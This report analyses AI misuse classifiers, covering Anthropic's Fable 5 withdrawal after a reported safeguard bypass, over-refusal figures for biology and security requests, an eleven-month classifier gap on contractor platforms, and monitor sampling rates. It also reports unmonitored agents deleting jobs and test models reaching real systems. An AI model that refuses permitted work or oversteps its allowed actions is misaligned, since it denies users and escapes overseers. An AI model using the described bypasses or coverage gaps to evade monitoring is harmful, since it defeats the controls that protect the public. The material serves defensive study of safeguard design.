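People usually object to a second guard because it blocks more harmless answers and uses more computing power. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, a second independent guard that could block answers on its own would reduce missed harmful responses from 50 to between 2 and 3, but raise the number of harmless answers blocked from 4,995 to about 9,965. Many operators would accept that trade for content about biological weapons but not for ordinary content.

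An operator who wants fewer misses has to pay for them somehow, though, and the usual alternative is to lower the threshold of the existing guard. The invented guard from the start of the report, which missed 15% of harmful responses at a threshold of 0.5 and 5% at 0.2, allows a comparison:

| Setup | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guard, threshold 0.5 | 15% | 3% |
| One guard, threshold 0.2 | 5% | 10% |
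| Two guards at 0.5, independent errors | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| Two guards at 0.5, correlation 0.3 | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Two guards at 0.5, identical errors | 15% | 3% |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, adding the second guard achieves nearly the same miss rate as lowering the threshold, with half the false alarms. If the guards make identical errors, the second guard adds expense but no benefit.

With three guards, the system can block a response when at least two flag it. If each guard misses 5% of harmful responses and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, independently of the others, this rule misses about 0.7% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless response in 10,000. Correlated errors would reduce the gain, and the operator has to run a third guard.

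False alarms rose as OpenAI tightened its safeguards. OpenAI reports SecureBio's results on BioTIER, a set of harmful biology requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. The safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. About half as many harmful requests got through, while wrongful refusals nearly quintupled. The main model and its classifiers had both changed, so the increase can't be attributed to an added guard alone. In OpenAI's test of the main model without monitors, refusals of harmless biology requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

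Wrongful refusals in biology mostly affect scientists. To address this, OpenAI lets vetted research organisations use a version with looser dual-use limits, but still blocks help with weapons and monitors their use. Safety then depends partly on how well OpenAI vets these organisations and how well they protect their accounts.

The topic classifier reduces the amount of compute needed. Suppose that 5% of traffic concerns biology and that the reasoning monitor uses 100 times as much compute as the topic classifier. At the recall and precision published in 2025, the classifier would escalate about 6.5% of traffic, and the cascade would use about 7.5% as much compute as running the reasoning monitor on everything. However, any harmful biology content that the topic classifier misses would not reach the reasoning monitor.

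## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass its safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained guard that blocked the reported method but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

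### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic launched two products based on the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for security teams and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic had started the programme in April because it wanted stronger safeguards before giving everyone a model this good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

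Fable 5's classifiers, which extend the Constitutional Classifiers, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user.

Rerouting makes false alarms cheaper, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. But a correct flag may no longer prevent all the harm, since the weaker model might still give an attacker some help. Suppose a harmful request does harm *H* on average if the stronger model handles it and *L* if the weaker one does. If the guard checks every request and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones, the average harm per harmful request is

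*mH* + (1 − *m*)*L* = *L* + *m*(*H* − *L*)

An operator that already offers the weaker model to the public has accepted the harm *L*, because an attacker could use that model directly. The guard affects only the harm above *L*, which is the miss rate multiplied by the gap in harm between the two models. With *H* = 100, *L* = 10 and a 5% miss rate, the average harm is 14.5, of which the guard's misses account for 4.5.

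The tests before launch went well. Fable 5 made no progress on any standard hacking task when testers did not try to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent it harmful single-message requests, both plain and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. By the calculation used for the earlier classifiers, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak implies only that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average.

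### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin works like a low threshold and also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a guard gives a plainly criminal request a score of 0.95 and an ambiguous one 0.6, and flags everything above 0.3. A disguise that lowers both scores by 0.4 gets the ambiguous request through at 0.2, but the criminal one still scores 0.55 and the guard flags it. With a threshold of 0.7, the same disguise would let the criminal request through.

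This protection fails if a disguise lowers the score far enough, as indirect wording often did with Qwen3Guard in Karne's experiment.

The margin mainly burdens people who work in the fields it covers. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and all of them triggered a classifier, the average would still be below 5%. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

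### From release to withdrawal in three days

The Amazon researchers had found a prompting method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of the report and contacted Anthropic.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. The AI Daily Brief, summarizing a Politico report, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information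 but would not commit to a withdrawal.

At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 because of a fault in safeguards that their version did not include. The government allowed a group of US organizations to use it again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

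### What the bypass exposed

Coinlive reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that anyone who got past Fable 5's protections could reach the advanced hacking abilities of Mythos. In this view, the guard was a single point of failure because the public product contained the full model and little else blocked access to its most dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too risky for public release. If the safeguards were easy to bypass, much of that risk would apply to Fable 5 too.

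According to the Politico report, officials also cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings about the bypass. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said Anthropic had declined to fix the problem when the government raised it.

The guard may have been only one reason for the controls. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another, possible Chinese access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this concern with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

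Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that many, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from using Fable 5 for those tasks.

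Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security expert, to review the report. Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris found the technique easy to use but argued that it showed normal defensive work. She wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass," because security teams need a model that can repair faulty code, explain why the repair matters and test that it works.

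According to Techzine, Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to read the report. She joined more than a hundred security leaders in asking the government to reverse the controls. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her experience is relevant because she had helped renegotiate an international export agreement to protect defensive security research.

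The main disagreement was over whether the same method would also have worked for more dangerous tasks. The comparison with weaker models shows that the answers in the report were not dangerous, but it does not show what else the method could have gotten Fable 5 to do. Sacks's argument is also incomplete, because a method that works for one kind of task exposes the full model only if it works for other kinds too, and nobody has published evidence that this one did. Anthropic said that the method had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

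Whether the guard made a mistake depends on the policy. In early July, Anthropic published rules that divide security work into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding flaws that other available models can find counts as low-risk, and much of that category falls within the safety margin. Under these rules, most of the answers in the Amazon report were minor misses. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Fable 5 was supposed to block it, so the single exploit demonstration looks like a more serious miss, even though it gave an attacker nothing new.

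Anthropic also argued that classifiers were only one of its safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and analyses traffic afterwards for patterns of misuse, keeping records of all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to support that analysis. But neither the classifiers nor the model's training stopped the researchers from getting answers, and the later analysis happens too late to block an answer.

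### What the repair proved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expected any information that still got through to be too vague to help an attacker. But it also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which many more people do than security research.

The 99% figure does not give the guard's miss rate on new techniques, because Anthropic built the classifier to stop this one. The overall miss rate is an average over all the techniques in use:

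*m* = Σ *w*_i *m*_i

Here *w*_i is the share of harmful requests that use technique *i*, and *m*_i is the guard's miss rate on them. Suppose attackers use ten techniques equally often, and the guard misses 50% of requests that use one technique and 5% of requests that use any of the other nine. The overall miss rate is 9.5%. A repair that cuts the miss rate on the weakest technique from 50% to 1% lowers the overall rate to 4.6%. If the attackers who relied on that technique then find another that works half the time, the overall rate returns to 9.5%, even though the guard still blocks 99% of requests in tests of the old technique.

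Attackers also share what they learn. If they all switch to the technique that works best, the overall miss rate is the highest *m*_i instead of the average. In the example, the repair would then cut the miss rate from 50% to 5%. This is a much larger gain, but one new technique would undo it once all the attackers switched to it.

A more useful test would measure how long skilled people need to find the next failure. Ziegler and colleagues did this with their story classifier and found that new attacks took longer to find after they retrained it on successful ones. Repairs like Anthropic's can therefore also help against unknown attacks, but someone has to measure that improvement separately.

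The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The Amazon researchers had already got past the earlier version, so expert testers can rate a guard highly even when it has a gap that someone else finds within days.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

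The industry had no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
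| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works for | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

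The combined score gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors cannot lower a level, but they can raise it if they think the score understates the danger, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same result would score zero because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

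If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, which would make it CJS-0 even though Moussouris found the technique easy. The officials could object that an easy bypass on a harmless task may be an early sign of a larger gap, which the scale does not count until somebody shows that it leads to something dangerous. Assessors could raise the level for that reason, but only by their own judgement.

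Capability gain also depends on how capable other companies' models are, so the same failure of the same guard becomes less severe on this scale as those models improve. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it makes the scale a poor measure of whether guards are getting better.

### Fewer false alarms in biology and security

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier, but estimated that this would take weeks or months.

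In August, a new classifier cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice to describe harmless topics in much more detail, and had retrained it on new data. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

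An 85% drop in reroutings can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If 10 of every 1,000 rerouted requests had been harmful, 1% of the flags were correct. If the new classifier reroutes only 150 of those requests, including all 10 harmful ones, the share rises to 6.7%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but gave no miss rate for either version. The 85% figure measures the benefit to users, but not whether the guard now misses more harmful requests.

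By August, the biology classifier was also rerouting requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A more capable fallback gives better answers to people whose requests the guard flags by mistake, but it could give more help to people whose requests are flagged correctly. A more capable fallback raises *L* in the formula for rerouting.

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and raised 60% fewer false alarms on security requests than Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Part of that drop probably came from a rule change. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, any user may now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often a method of attack.

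The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to behave in ways that led to export controls in June. Under the new rules in place by September, much of that behaviour would probably not count as a bypass. In one outside test, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, and Anthropic classed both as permitted.

Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because the underlying model had become better at hacking. With its safeguards off, it built a working exploit in 98.0% of trials on one version of the Firefox browser, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. The classifiers flagged every hacking test, and Opus 4.8 would have handled the flagged requests. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, but this holds only for requests that the classifiers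 flag.

On Anthropic's own set of harmful security requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers missed nothing. The company still wrote that it does "not expect our classifiers to be perfectly robust", and it hired outside testers to look for gaps:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on attacks and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce an exploit with help from a less capable model.
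- 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and on none of the harmful ones.

If Gray Swan's harmful questions were a random sample of harmful requests, no successes in 100 would put the miss rate below about 3%, at 95% confidence. The four exploits that Trajectory Labs produced show that a guard on one model cannot control what people do elsewhere with the answers it permits. However, Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar exploits unaided.

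### The pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The passage does not specify how low the classifiers' miss rate must be for the pause to end.

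Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but for other reasons. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

The rerouting formula shows why a guard that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In the earlier example, *H* was 100, *L* was 10, and a 5% miss rate added 4.5 to the average harm. If a new model doubles *H* to 200 and the fallback stays the same, a guard with the same miss rate adds 9.5. To return to 4.5, the operator would have to cut the miss rate to about 2.4%.

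An operator that cannot improve its guard quickly enough can widen the safety margin and accept more false alarms, or it can withhold the model. Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 in June and withheld its new models in November.

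## Eleven months in which Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractor traffic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. People working on those platforms did not need to bypass the classifiers, as the Amazon researchers had to do with Fable 5.

### One setting for both blocking and logging

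Contractors on these platforms chat with Claude models and judge the answers, and Anthropic uses their feedback to improve the models. About 50,000 people had access during the gap and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of them could hold open-ended conversations on any topic.

The contractor traffic carried a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The setting switched off both blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no flagged conversations from the platforms. The only remaining evidence was in the raw transcripts.

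Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out someone trying to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who is paid to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic deliberately exempts some other users from these classifiers, but it vets those users itself and checks that their organisation is legitimate and keeps information secure.

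### Why no accuracy test could have found the gap

This was a common-cause failure because two layers of protection, blocking and logging, depended on the same setting. Logging adds protection beyond blocking because reviewers can use the logs to investigate a user even after a block.

Suppose blocking and logging are each down 1% of the time, independently. Both are then down 0.01% of the time. If they also share a setting that is wrong 0.1% of the time, both are down about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Halving each layer's own downtime would only lower that to about 0.10%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the setting. A second classifier controlled by the same setting would not have helped either.

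Testers measure a classifier's accuracy by sending it labelled examples and counting its mistakes. The result applies only to traffic that reaches the classifier. In the formula for the residual harmful rate, coverage was zero on these platforms, so the classifier would have stopped no harmful responses, whatever its miss rate.

The red-teamers on the platforms asked for harmful content, and no classifier stopped them. This could have revealed the gap, but red-teamers often test a model with its classifiers off, so an unblocked answer may have looked normal.

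### What the later review could and could not find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the humans had written on the platforms during the eleven months. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read all the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

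The scan was itself a guard and could miss harmful conversations. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 missed 22% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. If Sonnet 5 independently missed truly harmful conversations at the same rate, it would have had a 22% chance of missing a single case but only about a 1% chance of missing all three of three cases. The review is therefore good evidence against widespread misuse but much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. Such a person might also have worded every request in the same indirect way, in which case the misses would not be independent and the scan could have missed every request.

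The evidence from the red-teaming transcripts is weaker. Anthropic had said that a malicious person could have got in as a red-teamer, and that person's conversations would have looked like other red-teaming. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no misuse. If those 30 were a random sample, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have contained misuse, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size.

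### Anthropic's conclusion and its critics

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the risk of a real attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, links this reasoning to the company's assumption that serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of use.

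The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long use is the greater danger but doubts that short conversations are harmless. Someone stuck on one last problem in making a weapon might need only a single good answer. Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right, because few people want to build such a weapon and an outsider had no obvious way to learn that the classifiers were off. But that is partly luck, and rud.is argues that such a long gap in such an important control is "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

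Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open. It had not counted the feedback platforms among the places where its models could cause harm, so it had no reason to check whether the classifiers covered them. Anthropic has since revised its estimate of the biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low. (It made the same change to its rating for misaligned models in August, but mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

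Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. In thezvi's view, this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, thezvi would now think it quite likely that they had found a route where no classifiers ran, rather than a jailbreak.

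A second incident on the same platforms fits that description. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had used a software flaw to get an access key. The key let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

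### Other ways a guard can fail to run

A wrong setting removes the guard from a whole route, while other faults are harder to notice because they remove it from a few requests at a time.

Most systems give the guard a time limit so that a slow check doesn't hold up the user. When a check exceeds the limit, the system has to continue without a verdict. If the guard reads only the finished response, a timeout leaves that response unchecked. Timeouts matter less if the guard checks the text repeatedly. In CARE's main setup, the guard checks each token twice before the user sees it, so the text usually gets another check after one times out.

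Timeouts are also more likely on long responses, which take longer to check, and detailed harmful instructions tend to be long. If 0.1% of all responses time out but 2% of the harmful ones do, an operator who looks only at the average will see 99.9% coverage, even though only 98% of harmful responses are checked.

Overload has the same effect on a larger scale. When traffic rises faster than the operator can add guard servers, checks queue up and many time out together. In a cascade, an overloaded first stage also leaves the second stage with nothing to examine, even if it is working.

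New products create another kind of gap, because someone has to connect each one to the guard. A large company may offer the same model through a website, a phone app, an API, several cloud providers and internal tools. If it has 30 of these routes, and each has a 99% chance of being connected correctly, the chance that all of them are is only 74%.

Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour after the fact, and rud.is reports that one monitor examines 25% of the riskier actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, the monitor has an 86% chance of examining at least one of 1,000 similar bad actions, but it will almost certainly miss a bad action that happens only once. In one incident, staff discovered that unmonitored agents were running on a sensitive computing cluster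 only after one of them deleted many other jobs.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a guard gives no verdict, the system can either let the text through (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). If the guard is unavailable for 1,000 requests and one in 1,000 responses is harmful, failing open delivers about one harmful response, while failing closed withholds that one and about 999 harmless ones.

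Let *H* be the harm done by delivering a harmful response, *W* the cost of withholding a harmless one, and *h* the share of responses that are harmful. Failing closed is the better choice when

*hH* > (1 − *h*)*W*

If *h* is one in 1,000, failing closed is justified only when a harmful response does more than 999 times as much damage as withholding a harmless one. An insult usually won't meet that standard, but usable instructions for a biological weapon would, even if they were a thousand times rarer. Without its guard, a system may not be able to distinguish a biology question from a recipe. The operator then has to decide by product or by model whether to fail closed, for example by doing so only on the most capable model.

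This calculation leaves out two things that favour failing closed. It assumes the requests during an outage are a typical mix, but an attacker who notices the guard is down can send many harmful ones. It also treats the length of the outage as fixed. Users complain when a service stops answering, so an operator will often fix a guard that fails closed within hours. A guard that fails open causes no complaints, so the fault can last until someone happens to look, and this one lasted eleven months, or about 8,000 hours.

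The system has less disruptive options than a flat refusal. It can retry the guard, use a smaller backup guard, or send the request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does after a flag. If a buffer is holding back the latest text, the system can also pause until the guard recovers. A short pause inconveniences the user much less than losing the answer.

A rule to fail closed would not by itself have prevented the contractor gap, because no check had failed. The setting had switched off blocking, so the system had no missing verdict to react to. A stricter design would release text only with a recorded approval from the guard. Each exemption would cover a named account for a limited time, and the system would log it separately.

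In July, Anthropic disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a test environment was misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

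### Checks that would expose a gap

The most direct check is to send a request the guard should always flag and see whether the system stops it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering commentary on the disclosure, recommends sending such requests regularly and treating the guard as broken as soon as one gets through. Antivirus software has long had a harmless test file for the same purpose.

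The planted request has to take the same path as a real one. If a tester sends it straight to the classifier, the classifier will flag it even when a setting has disconnected the classifier from contractor traffic. To test the contractor platforms, someone would have had to log in with an ordinary contractor account and type the request there. One such request a day on every route would have exposed the gap within a day.

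Partial gaps take longer to find. If one server in 50 is running without the guard and requests go to servers at random, a planted request has a 2% chance of reaching the faulty server. With one planted request an hour, the chance of finding the fault is 38% within the first day and 97% within the first week.

The operator can find partial gaps better by comparing the number of responses the model's servers produce with the number of verdicts the guard returns. If there are a million responses and 980,000 verdicts, 2% of responses went unchecked. The two counts have to come from separate systems, because a setting that stops the guard may also stop its logs. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests having an independent service record each request and the settings in force before the request goes through, so that software can later match these records with the results.

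The operator also has to compare the counts for each route separately. A route with 0.5% of the traffic and no guard lowers total coverage only to 99.5%, a gap an engineer could easily attribute to timeouts. Counting at the model's servers also includes routes that nobody remembered to list, such as the one the contractors opened with their access key.

Counts can't show whether the system acts on the verdicts. The bug from Anthropic's 2025 bounty let text through after a flag, but every response had a verdict, so the counts would have matched. A planted request would have exposed the bug if the tester had checked what reached the user, not only whether the guard had raised a flag.

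An even simpler alarm, triggered when a guard on a busy route flags nothing for a week, would probably have caught the contractor gap. If the classifiers had flagged only the 1,197 transcripts that the later review found, they would have produced about 25 flags a week. False alarms would have added many more. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day. The rate on contractor traffic could have been much lower, but a week without a flag should still have prompted someone to investigate.

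Anthropic said it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same gap in their own systems. The Next Web reported that, as of mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable.
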